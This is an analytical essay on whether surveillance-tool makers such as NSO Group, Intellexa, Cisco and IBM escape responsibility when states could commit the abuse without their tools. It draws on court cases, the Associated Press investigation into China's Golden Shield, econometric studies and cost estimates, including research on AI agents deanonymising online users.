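# Surveillance tools and the responsibility of those who build them when states already have the capacity

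## Surveillance tools, developers and the claim that the state could do it anyway

Surveillance technology is equipment and software for watching people or gathering information about them, often without their knowledge. Police forces and intelligence agencies use it to investigate crime and terrorism, and some also use it against journalists, lawyers and political opponents. Private companies supply much of it. More than 80 countries have reportedly bought spyware, which secretly breaks into a device and takes data from it, according to the Atlantic Council's *404 Accountability Not Found* (2025). Academic researchers also contribute by publishing methods that others can apply.

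When a government misuses a surveillance tool, the tool's developers often make the counterfactual state capacity argument, which is that they bear little or no responsibility for the abuse because the government could have committed it without their tool. Arms dealers made a similar case long before anyone sold software. The developers may be right about the facts, since a rich state with a large intelligence service has many ways to follow a dissident, but that doesn't settle whether they are responsible.

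### The tools and the people who make them

Five kinds of tool come up repeatedly.

- Network monitoring equipment reads traffic as it crosses a phone or internet network. Even where encryption hides the content, the remaining data (who contacted which address, and how often) reveals who has links with whom. As the Council of the European Union explains in its *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), governments can use this lawfully to find people who visit terrorist sites, or use it to map a whole population by religion or politics.
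- Phone spyware gives a distant operator covert access to a handset. With Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, the operator can copy messages and photos, record calls and switch on the microphone and camera. Its declared purpose is the pursuit of terrorists and serious criminals.
- Device extraction tools copy the contents of a phone or computer that the police physically hold, usually to get evidence from a suspect's device.
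- Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces. Border officers use it to check passports, and detectives use it to put a name to someone on camera.
- Analysis of public data joins up scattered things that people have posted themselves, as fraud investigators and reporters have long done by hand. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News with the direct identifiers removed. The agents named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly.

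Vendors market spyware, device extraction and network monitoring as "must-have" tools against crime and terrorism, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes in *Opacity dominates high risk surveillance industry*.

All of these tools are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. Specialists in export control sometimes use the term more narrowly. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out in October 2024 that the surveillance items on the EU's control list were "single-use", since their makers designed them for police and intelligence agencies. It kept "truly dual-use" for technology with a civilian market, such as face recognition or deep packet inspection, a way of examining network traffic that also helps companies fend off attacks. The difference affects how much a developer can guess about a buyer. Someone who writes a network filter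 may never think of a secret police force, but a developer of Pegasus, which NSO says it sells only to governments, knows that every customer means to spy on somebody, even without knowing whom.

A developer here is anyone who designs, builds, sells, maintains or publishes the tool, including the company, its engineers and researchers who post methods online. Downstream abuse is wrongful use by a customer or by anyone who gets hold of the tool later. In Greece, for example, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered in March 2022 that his phone carried Predator, spyware from Intellexa. Four months later the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis learned that someone had targeted him with it too, as Amnesty International recounts in *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026).

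### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The state could commit the abuse without this tool.
2. So supplying the tool leaves the victims no worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. A developer is responsible for a harm only so far as the developer made a difference to it.
4. So the developer is not responsible for the abuse, or is less responsible than it first appears.

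Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because premise 1 concerns what a state *could* do and premise 2 needs a claim about what it *would* do. An agency that could assign six officers to follow a critic for a month may well not bother. If it hacks the critic instead because hacking takes fewer resources, the critic is worse off after all. A defender of the argument can replace "could" with "would", but the amended premise is much harder to establish. It also has to hold for the actual victims. A state may be able to tap every journalist in its capital but, without the tool, have no way of reaching one who has fled abroad.

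People support premise 1 in three ways, which call for different evidence.

In the own-capacity version, the claim is that the state already has an equivalent tool or could build one. A spyware vendor might say that its customer's intelligence service employs engineers who could have written the same program. The law professor Asaf Lubin has made the related claim that, without commercial spyware, the police would have forced software companies to build backdoors into their products and help use them. Critics writing in Lawfare doubt this because agencies have other lawful ways to intercept communications, each with its own legal limits. If the critics are right, the state does have alternatives, but some require a judge's permission, and a journalist the state wants to monitor might fare much better under those.

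In the replacement version of the claim, another supplier would have provided the tool. An engineer offered a job at a spyware firm reasons this way when she tells herself that the firm will hire someone else if she refuses. Some evidence supports the claim for companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found in its data on the trade that governments that used to buy from FinFisher and Hacking Team later turned to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. For individuals, Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, recommends saying instead that someone else *might* do it, and might do it later or less well.

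The availability version of the claim is that anyone can already get the capability, so publishing or releasing it adds nothing. Lermen and colleagues defended their decision to publish partly on this ground, writing that any moderately sophisticated actor could already do what they did with existing models. Yet they held back their code and exact prompts because releasing code would have made such attacks trivial. They therefore applied the argument to the paper but not to the software. That seems right, because a capability within reach of anyone with some skill may still be out of reach for many people who want it.

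Evidence for one version of the claim can also weaken another. If a government looks for a new vendor when its old one collapses, that suggests it cannot build the tool itself. The Carnegie Endowment's evidence that governments replace vendors is therefore some evidence against the version that says they have their own capacity. It is not strong evidence, because a state may buy a tool it could build in order to save time or money.

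### What "responsible" covers

Premise 3 depends on the meaning of "responsible", which people use in several senses. One is causal: a developer is responsible if their act helped to bring about the harm. The argument is strongest when applied to this sense. A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, so if the abuse would have happened anyway, the tool was not a but-for cause of it. The tool may still have been the means by which the abuse took place.

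Blame is a separate question because it depends on what a person knew, believed and intended. In *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen (2019) imagines a woman called Sneaky, who is innocent but behaves so oddly that any reasonable observer would suspect her of serious mischief. Thomsen argues that watching her is wrong, since there is no mischief to uncover, but that the person who reasonably decides to watch her deserves no blame. Conversely, a developer can deserve blame for a sale that made no difference. Suppose a company believes that its spyware will give a secret police force a power it lacks, sells it anyway, and later learns that the force already had an equivalent. That discovery does not make the company's willingness to sell any less blameworthy.

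A developer's legal liability depends on local law and on what a prosecutor or claimant can prove. On 26 February 2026 an Athens court sentenced Tal Dilian, founder of the spyware company Intellexa, and three other people over the Predator wiretapping scandal. Dilian said he would appeal. In the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026), John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called it the first conviction and prison sentence for a spyware company executive. The case is an exception in a trade with weak oversight and patchy law, as Berger (2026) describes in *Litigating Commercial Spyware*. A developer can do wrong even if no court can reach them. In *We need to talk*, Kwiatkowski (2019) lists "Everything I do is legal" among the stock defences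 of security professionals, and replies that authoritarian states make plenty of immoral things legal.

A duty to repair harm, by compensating victims or by telling them what happened and handing over evidence, can fall even on people who are not to blame. The Atlantic Council has explored whether spyware victims in the United States and Britain could sue under the law on abnormally dangerous activities, which can make a firm that stores explosives pay for an accident even if it took every care. A vendor that kept the fee and holds the records may owe its customer's victims some help, even if a rival would have sold the same tool. The argument that the state could have done it anyway is weakest here, because its defenders would have to explain why a sale the rival never made cancels the vendor's duty to repair harm from its own.

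### The claim that only the user is responsible

Spyware executives more often argue that the customer is responsible for how the tool is used, a defence that is easy to confuse with the counterfactual one. In July 2021, after reporters had obtained a list of alleged potential Pegasus targets, an NSO spokesman compared his company to a car manufacturer, saying in BBC News' *Pegasus spyware seller* that when a drunk driver hits somebody, you go to the driver. NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, made the same point in Axios' *Spyware company NSO Group tries to makes its case in Washington* (2023), saying that governments operate the tool, choose the targets and receive the intelligence. Dilian told the Greek press in 2026 that his firm was "a technology provider, not mercenaries", as To Vima reported, and that the authorities "define targets", in the words of in.gr's *Tal Dilian to Mega* (2026).

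Aronashvili (2022), the head of an Israeli cybersecurity company, gives the fullest defence of this position in *Governments Should Decide Who Gets to Buy Spyware*. He treats hacking tools as weapons and argues that responsibility for spyware should lie, as it does for tanks and missiles, with those who use it and with the governments that license its export. He adds that a private firm cannot meaningfully monitor classified operations and lacks a government's experience in judging foreign states. He also thinks a company should not decide which tools the police may use.

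That last point is a serious one, because few people would want a software company to choose which investigations a democratic police force may run. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *How Surveillance Firms Use ‘Democracy’ As a Cover for Serving ICE*, Garrett Langley, who runs the American camera company Flock, similarly says that voters' representatives should determine what is acceptable. This argument gives much less reason to defer to a customer that holds no free elections. Aronashvili is also inconsistent about how much responsibility vendors bear. Early in the article he says the burden does not fall "on the vendors alone", which leaves room for them to share it, but later he says a firm that sold only to approved countries cannot reasonably be held responsible at all.

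The view that only the user is responsible doesn't depend on what the state could have done otherwise. A crash could not have happened without the car, yet people blame the driver and not the manufacturer. Anyone who holds the user-only view can say the same about spyware that gave a poor police force a power it could have got nowhere else. Proof that a vendor helped its customer pick targets would defeat the user-only view, but not the claim that a rival would have sold the same product. Anyone judging such a company therefore has to answer the two defences separately, though executives tend to offer them together. The Axios article that quotes Shohat on who operates Pegasus also reports NSO's argument that its tools are preferable to more dangerous ones from Russia and China. This is the claim that a rival would supply the tools anyway, with the addition that the rival's tools would be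 worse.

Dilian maintains that responsibility for lawful use lies with the authorities that buy and operate the technology, according to To Vima. He may be right about who gave the orders, but sending every complaint to the user offers victims little when the user belongs to the same state that has to investigate. Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials in July 2024. The later Athens ruling punished some of the "enablers" but not whoever ordered the spying, as the digital rights network EDRi observes in *Predatorgate*. A court's failure to reach the guilty does not refute the user-only view as a moral principle.

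### The need for a baseline

Premise 2 of the counterfactual argument depends on a baseline, which is what philosophers call the situation we compare against when we say someone is worse off. Thomsen needs a baseline to decide when surveillance is proportionate, meaning that the good it brings about at least equals the bad, and he considers three candidates.

Thomsen compares surveillance with the situation in which the agent acts so that there is none, usually by not starting it and sometimes by stopping it. He rejects a comparison with the situation beforehand, using a case he calls Stunting. The police install cameras in a capital city full of unrest, and crime falls moderately. Unknown to them, the mood was already improving, and the cameras caused such resentment that crime fell less than it would have without them. The cameras look like a success compared with the previous month, even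 though they did harm. Thomsen also rejects a comparison with a situation with no police, because their presence alone deters some crime and nobody should credit that effect to the cameras.

The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. In an invented example, an agency hacked 30 journalists last year. Judges have since begun to refuse warrants, so with its old methods it would have hacked 20 this year. With newly bought spyware it hacks 60. The spyware accounts for 30 extra victims measured against last year, but 40 measured against what would have happened without it. If a rival vendor would otherwise have supplied a product that led to 55 victims, the figure drops to 5. Similarly, the tool's added capacity is the difference between what an agency *can* do with and without it over the same period.

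Thomsen's baseline needs adjusting before it fits developers. He writes about whoever carries out the surveillance, who can choose that there be none, whereas a developer can only choose not to supply the tools. A fair baseline for developers is therefore a world in which this developer holds back and everyone else, including the state and rival vendors, responds as they really would. A baseline without any surveillance would attribute all of the abuse to the developer and assume from the start that the counterfactual argument is false, while one in which a perfect substitute is immediately available would assume that the argument is true.

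Even with the right baseline, comparing an act with its absence ignores every other option the agent had, as Thomsen notes. A vendor may show that refusing the sale would have changed nothing and still have passed over a better option, such as selling a more limited product. Thomsen therefore ends by preferring a test of necessity, which takes the alternatives into account.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about a particular agency at a particular time, and its truth depends on the agency's engineers, its budget and the vendors willing to deal with it. Premise 2 is mostly factual once the baseline is fixed, but someone must still decide whether a woman is worse off when the state reads her messages and never acts on them. Premise 3 is a moral claim. Anyone who thinks that people are responsible for what they take part in, whether or not it changes the outcome, would have no reason to reconsider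 even if an auditor proved that the secret police already had an identical program.

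## Finding out what the state could do without the tool

Whether a state could have committed an abuse without a particular tool depends on the agency, the date and the abuse. Anyone judging this should write down all three first, then ask what that agency could have done at that time with the people and equipment it had, plus anything it could have built soon enough to matter.

Describing the abuse takes the most care. Police almost anywhere can lock a person up and beat them without software, so if the abuse is "torturing dissidents", the own-capacity version of the argument always succeeds. Surveillance tools usually help with an earlier step, finding out who the dissidents are. One man who practises Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, says the officers who tortured him brought up his emails and a Falun Gong website he had created anonymously. Scheffer (2026), in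 *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, quotes the account from a court brief. The officers needed no help to pour ice water on a prisoner, so the question in his case is whether they could have found out who created the website without the tool.

A claim that the state could have built the tool itself also needs a date. Suppose a security ministry buys a foreign system in 2003, and its own engineers would have finished an equivalent in 2009. The ministry could, in a sense, have built its own, but that is irrelevant to the case of someone it used the foreign system to track down in 2005.

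### The evidence and how it misleads

Police and intelligence services rarely publish an honest list of what they can do, so the evidence is mostly indirect, and each of the usual kinds can mislead. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, drew on most of them, including leaked emails, government blueprints, procurement records and interviews with more than 100 engineers, executives, officials and police officers.

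- Tenders and procurement notices show who wanted to buy what, and when. They don't show that the product arrived or worked, or that the buyer could not have made its own. Counting police contracts also exaggerates the amount of surveillance, because many of them are for office supplies or building work.
- Leaked contracts, ledgers and blueprints are more precise. A ledger records a payment, though, while a blueprint records only an intention. Leaks are also lopsided. The AP's leaked emails came from one Chinese surveillance company, and its rivals' products may have mattered just as much.
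- Marketing material is good evidence of what a vendor hoped to sell and to whom, but poor evidence of performance. A Cisco presentation from 2008 put the share of Falun Gong material on the web that its products could identify at over 90%. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the government of Xinjiang, the region where China detained around a million people, told the AP that technology companies had called their software perfect. "It's all a myth," he said.
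- Officials may exaggerate their powers to frighten opponents or understate them to avoid criticism. Former officials can speak more freely, but each of them usually saw only one office.
- Later domestic products prove that a country's engineers could make such a thing eventually. They say little about an earlier date, and some are copies of foreign products.

A record of an agency's failed attempt to do something is often better evidence than any of these. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, officials concluded in secret meetings that the police had missed the warning signs because they couldn't identify the people they regarded as extremists, according to three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time. The police already had databases running on American products, but nobody had connected them. This is fairly direct evidence of what the police could not do in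 2009, though it relies on the engineers' memories.

### The Golden Shield and the case against Cisco

The Golden Shield is a national surveillance system for the Chinese police. It links population databases with internet monitoring and identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. In 2011 a group of Falun Gong practitioners sued Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, in a California federal court. They said the company had helped the Chinese authorities find and torture them. The plaintiffs are now thirteen Chinese nationals and one American.

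*Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. The plaintiffs say the police chose Cisco in 2001 to submit the high-level design for a national security network, and that Cisco later won several contracts. Cisco's engineers in San Jose then allegedly designed a database system that national, provincial and city officers could search.

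The plaintiffs also allege that Cisco customised the system for use against Falun Gong. They say Cisco built a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity typical of practitioners, so that the police could identify individual users. They say it also supplied a tool for spotting pictures that practitioners tended to forward by email. After delivery, they say, Cisco kept the network running, added new Falun Gong signatures to regular software upgrades and trained officers, including agents of Office 610, which the Communist Party had set up to persecute the movement.

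The plaintiffs claim that the Chinese authorities wanted to know practitioners' addresses, purchases, contacts and relatives, but China did not have the technology for this at the time, so the authorities went to Western companies. Each of the thirteen Chinese plaintiffs also says that the police could not have detected them without the Golden Shield.

The Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead in July 2023. To hold Cisco liable for aiding and abetting, the plaintiffs had to show, among other things, that its help had a substantial effect on the crimes. The judges found this plausible, citing the scale of Cisco's technical help, its use to identify, detain and torture practitioners, and the Chinese authorities' lack of equivalent tools at the time. They compared the case with an earlier one in which a foreign leader's support counted for more because an embargo blocked other supplies.

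The judges gave the supplier's contribution more weight when the state lacked the capacity itself. They did not make that lack a condition of liability, so Cisco would not necessarily have won by proving that Chinese engineers could have built the same system.

All of this rested on untested allegations. Cisco had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, and at that stage judges must assume the facts in the complaint are true and ask only whether they would support a claim. The trial judge had made the same assumption in 2014 but reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the complaint did not show a substantial effect on the abuses.

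The allegation about capacity also has a weakness. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) dates the start of China's crackdown on Falun Gong to 1999 and the start of the Golden Shield's operation to 2003, so the authorities evidently persecuted practitioners for several years without it. By one estimate the movement had 70 to 100 million followers in 1999, and the police would have had little need for a computer to find many of them. This helps Cisco if the abuse in question is the crackdown as a whole, but much less in the case of someone the police found through an anonymous website.

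### Cisco's answer, and what the Supreme Court decided

Cisco's lawyer told the Supreme Court in April 2026 that the company "vigorously disputes" the allegations (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). Cisco had told the AP that the case could bring a flood of lawsuits against American companies "merely for legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief on Cisco's side, also describes the sales as lawful and permitted by Commerce Department rules. Cisco also argued that the police could have used its products lawfully. The Ninth Circuit replied that a product with lawful uses can still be of substantial help in a crime.

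Whether Cisco's equipment was "off-the-shelf" matters for the question of capacity. If Cisco sold the Chinese police the same equipment that it sold to banks and universities, the police could perhaps have bought something similar from another company. That would support the replacement version of the argument, but it wouldn't be evidence of what Chinese engineers could build. If Cisco's staff wrote software to recognise Falun Gong members, "off-the-shelf" is the wrong description. A trial might have established which account is true.

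There will probably never be one. On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) by six votes to three. The main claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over certain violations of international law. The majority held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the statute, and that Cisco therefore could not be liable under it for aiding and abetting. The American plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that the act doesn't cover people who merely help the torturer. Two of the three dissenters agreed with that part of the result.

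The Court ruled on who may sue whom under which statute. It made no finding on whether Cisco had helped the Chinese police or whether they had needed its help. Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, points out that the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Davis Polk, Cisco's law firm, says in *Complete Supreme Court victory for Cisco in landmark Alien Tort Statute case* (2026) that the decision effectively ends the litigation.

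It would therefore be wrong to cite the Supreme Court as having cleared Cisco, or the Ninth Circuit as having established that China lacked the technology. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent is also easy to misuse. Her statement that Chinese engineers "lacked the technical expertise" to create the system sounds like a finding when quoted alone, but she was restating the complaint, as she explains at the start of the passage.

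### What the Associated Press found

The AP's evidence is independent of the lawsuit. Kang reports that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over a quarter of a century, and sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to police, government agencies and surveillance firms. Classified blueprints show that IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield in 2009.

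Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who studied the Chinese police's use of American technology, told the AP that China's own capability had been "close to zero". A former police official from Xinjiang said that China "didn't have this kind of thing before".

The companies' replies varied. The table draws on Kang's report and the Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, which covers the technologies one by one.

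| Company | What the AP reported | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Worked with Huadi on national policing and intelligence systems in 2009 | Called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said any misuse was outside its control |
| Dell | With its then subsidiary VMWare, sold storage and cloud software to police, or to bodies supplying them with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022 | Said it carries out "rigorous due diligence" on US export controls |
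| Microsoft | Policing systems, including some in Xinjiang, ran its software | Said it found no evidence of knowingly selling to the military or police for Golden Shield updates |
| Thermo Fisher | Marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as suited to "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans" | Said the kits cannot distinguish specific ethnic groups |
| Esri | Sold mapping software for a national police system in 2009 | Denied involvement |

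The investigation gives stronger evidence about who supplied the equipment than about what would have happened without it. A police force can run entirely on American products because it has no alternative or because it likes them best. German, Japanese and Korean companies were also selling to China, although the AP found that American firms were by far the biggest suppliers. Weber's "close to zero" bears on the counterfactual, but it is one researcher's summary of a large country over many years. Together with the former official's account, it makes the plaintiffs' allegation about the early 2000s more believable, but it doesn't show how long Chinese engineers would have taken to catch up.

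### What happens when a police force gains the capacity

If the Chinese police could already find the people they wanted, new surveillance systems should have made little difference to whom they arrested. Xu tested something close to this with data from about 3,000 Chinese counties. The central government introduced the Golden Shield in stages, so some counties had a working system years before others did. Xu compared the change in the early counties with the change in the rest over the same years, a method known as difference-in-differences:

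effect = (after − before, in counties with the system) − (after − before, in counties without it)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all counties alike, such as a nationwide crackdown. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the systems, as they roughly did before the systems arrived.

Xu first looked at local spending on police, prosecutors and courts. About 40 prefectures, which are groups of counties, had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Spending in the early group then rose 11.6% more than in the others. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gave a difference of 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The cost of the Golden Shield does not explain the rise, because the central government paid most of it.

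To study political prisoners, Xu used the second phase, which added networks of street cameras in three waves that began operating in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The data covered 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. Xu estimated that counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more activists a year than they would have without them, which is large relative to the average of 0.13 per county. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, though by the second method it was then only 0.04.

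These findings are evidence against the idea that ordinary police work was already as good as the system. But we can't tell from them whether China needed foreign suppliers, because counties with and without the system belonged to the same state and could have drawn on the same companies. The prisoner records are also incomplete, and by 2017 the two groups of counties again had about the same number of political prisoners. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

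*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied face recognition using data that included 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. It found that local unrest led governments to buy more face recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Because the places with the most unrest buy the most, a simple comparison between cities could make the technology look useless even where it works.

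Newer research examines cameras and face recognition separately. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras across China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. Cameras did suppress protest in the most heavily watched spots, but only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a little further away. The city-level result is a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat the number of cameras as a measure of a state's capacity to identify people.

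Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring makes ordinary Chinese citizens more obedient at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risks of disobeying.

### Mistakes about whose capacity it is, and when

Not every officer can use whatever any part of the government owns, though people often talk about "the state" as if they could. The case of Clearview AI shows this. The American company copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites and sold police departments a search engine for faces. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported in January 2020 that the Indiana State Police had used it to identify a man who shot someone in a park. The gunman had no driving licence or adult arrest record, so he was not in the government databases that the police would normally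 search, but Clearview matched him to a video on social media.

Federal intelligence agencies might have been able to collect the same photographs, but that would have helped a detective in Indiana only if one of them had done so, had permission to share the results and was willing to help with a shooting in a park. The same is true of a city police department that wants to identify a peaceful protester. Federal powers should count as the department's only if there is evidence of a working arrangement for sharing them, such as records of past requests and how long the answers took.

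Sharing of this kind may even be the main thing a new tool provides. Xu describes how the Golden Shield automatically alerts the local police when someone on a blacklist books a ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials. The railway already had records of who had bought a ticket and the police knew whom they wanted to stop, but the system combined this information in time for officers to act.

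It is also a mistake to judge what a state could do in the past by what it can do today. Analysts estimate that China now has one surveillance camera for every two people, and it sells surveillance technology to Iran and Russia. Someone who knows this may find it hard to believe that China ever needed Cisco, but the cameras of 2025 are not evidence of what its police could do in 2001, when Cisco was bidding. Cisco's managers also could not have considered those cameras at the time, which matters for judging blame. The reverse mistake is to judge present capacity by the past. "Close to zero" may fairly describe the early years, but it is no use to a vendor thinking of selling to the Chinese police now.

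Plans can also make a state seem more capable than it is. China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield in 1998, the central government began to fund it in 2001, and it started operating in 2003. By the end of 2005, only about one prefecture in eight had finished the first phase. Anyone who cited the 1998 proposal as proof that the police could already track people online would have been at least five years early, and more than seven years early for most of the country.

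Some plans change for political rather than technical reasons. Suining County in Jiangsu province began grading its residents from A to D, with deductions for unauthorised petitions. According to the magazine Noema, the mayor had to apologise and revise the scheme after a public backlash. An announcement of the original plan would have been poor evidence of what Suining's officials could do a few years later.

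### Capacity that earlier suppliers helped to create

Even an accurate account of a state's present capacity leaves out where that capacity came from. Landasoft, a company based in Shanghai, used to sell i2, a program for police analysts that IBM acquired in 2011. Landasoft then went independent, and by April 2015 it was showing similar software at an exhibition in Xinjiang. One of Landasoft's project managers wrote in an email that the AP obtained that "the platform is developed based on i2."

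Landasoft's software powered a system in Xinjiang that combined data from many sources and identified people for the police to investigate. In one week of 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has not allowed sales to the Xinjiang or Tibetan police since 2015. It also says it has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau.

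A supplier that helped create a state's capacity can't fairly use that capacity as an excuse, so the comparison has to start before the supplier's first sale. Someone who inspected this system in 2017 would have found a Chinese company, Landasoft, supplying the Chinese police, which would have looked like the state's own capacity. But Landasoft's program came from i2, so IBM couldn't fairly argue that i2 made no difference because the police had Landasoft's program.

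But if a company with no part in that history offers the Xinjiang police a similar product today, what it adds depends on what they have now, whoever originally supplied it. The first seller's conduct therefore makes the next seller's contribution look smaller, which is uncomfortable. I think this is correct as a measurement, but whether it should also reduce the second seller's blame is a separate moral question.

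One can also overstate the early suppliers' role. Copying i2 took skilled engineers, who might otherwise have copied another program or produced their own a few years later. China has also invested heavily in its own industry, and Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese AI firms innovated more after winning government contracts. Foreign sales probably gave the state this capacity sooner, but nobody has shown how much sooner.

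Early sales also did not always make the police independent of foreign companies. Engineers told the AP that when Xinjiang expanded its surveillance after 2014, officials favoured Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign software, partly because the software had to work with systems that Americans had built. The flow of American technology did not slow considerably until 2019, after sanctions and public outrage. Chinese companies have since built on that technology and replaced some of it. A developer considering a sale should therefore ask what the buyer could learn or copy from the product. IBM had ended its relationship with Landasoft about three years before that week in 2017.

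## Working out what the tool adds in cost, scale and accuracy

When a developer says that a state can already do what a new tool does, the state can often do it only to a few people and at high cost. American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, at an average cost of $92,963 each, according to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). The count leaves out foreign intelligence, but it is still small for a country that has the equipment to tap almost any phone. Investigators also ran into encryption in 525 of the taps and could not read the messages in 486 of those. Spyware copies messages from the handset, so even at the same cost it would let an agency read messages it could not read through a wiretap.

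### The components of added capacity

A tool can add capacity in at least six areas: cost per person, the number of people the agency can reach, speed, accuracy, secrecy and the number of officials who have to cooperate. It may transform one without changing the others.

Lawyers have thought hardest about cost. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour, so five agents following someone on foot cost $250 an hour. Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* gives two more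 of the paper's figures, up to $275 an hour for covert pursuit by car and as little as $0.04 an hour for tracking a phone. At those rates, 28 days of continuous tracking costs $184,800 by car and about $27 by phone. The estimates exclude equipment and the time spent reviewing the results.

As a rule of thumb for American courts, Bankston and Soltani propose that a tracking technique violates a person's expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the previous one. A developer could use the same threshold as a warning sign, though it can miss a series of smaller reductions. If five successive products each cost a third as much as the one before, none would reach the threshold, but together they would cut the cost by a factor of 243.

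A lower cost increases the number of people an agency can reach only if nothing else holds it back:

people reached = the smallest of (budget ÷ cost per person), (staff hours ÷ hours per person) and (people on whom there is usable data)

Speed matters most when the target can get away. A journalist's source who flies out tomorrow is safe from a method that takes a week. For the same reason, it mattered that China's Golden Shield could alert local police as soon as someone on a blacklist bought a train ticket.

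Accuracy covers both how many of its targets an agency finds and how many of the people it identifies are not targets. A tool can raise both numbers, which puts people who merely resemble a dissident at greater risk.

Some surveillance methods are also harder to detect than others. A person may notice an officer following them, but not software reading their public posts. People who don't know they are being watched can't complain or sue, and outsiders will later find it hard to count them.

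The more officials an operation needs, the more likely it is to be disrupted, because any of them might object, refuse, stall, warn the target or talk to a reporter. An American wiretap needs a judge's authorisation, and both judges and prosecutors must report it afterwards. A five-person tail needs five officers and someone to send them. If each of *n* officials independently has a probability *p* of disrupting the operation, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 2%, the chance of no disruption is 36% for an operation that needs 50 people and 94% for one that needs three.

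Real officials are not independent of one another, and a secret police force may gain little here because it recruits people who won't object. A tool can also create potential leakers at the vendor, as shown by the emails from a Chinese surveillance company that reached the Associated Press. Still, where officials are reluctant to spy on critics, a tool could add a lot without saving any money.

### A measurement with pseudonymous internet users

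The Hacker News study by Lermen and colleagues measures several of these components directly. The researchers chose 338 users whose real identities they could check, and gave anonymised versions of their profiles to AI agents that ran on language models. The agents named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the other 87. They correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, for work that would take a human investigator hours.

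Older software could not have done this. In a separate test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 90% precision, a statistical method adapted from earlier research found 0.1% of the matches, and the language models found about 55%. Nearly all of the capacity would be new to an agency whose only alternative was that kind of software.

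The researchers warn that their test profiles are probably easier to identify than real ones. People who are open about who they are may reveal more in their posts than people who use a pseudonym, even with the obvious clues removed. The tests also don't show whether the results would hold for people who actively try to stay anonymous, a question raised by one reader of the researchers' blog post.

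Identification rates are much lower on real anonymous material. Anthropic, an AI company, published 1,250 interviews, with names removed, about how people use AI at work. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of the 125 scientists among the interviewees. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also used a language model to help write 822 artificial interviews, each based on public facts about a real person. The best models correctly named 47% to 48% of these people. The gap is partly due to the difficulty of verifying matches, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real interviewees, so 3.4% may be too low. Another reason is that the artificial interviews were about people who had advertised themselves online.

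### What $100,000 buys
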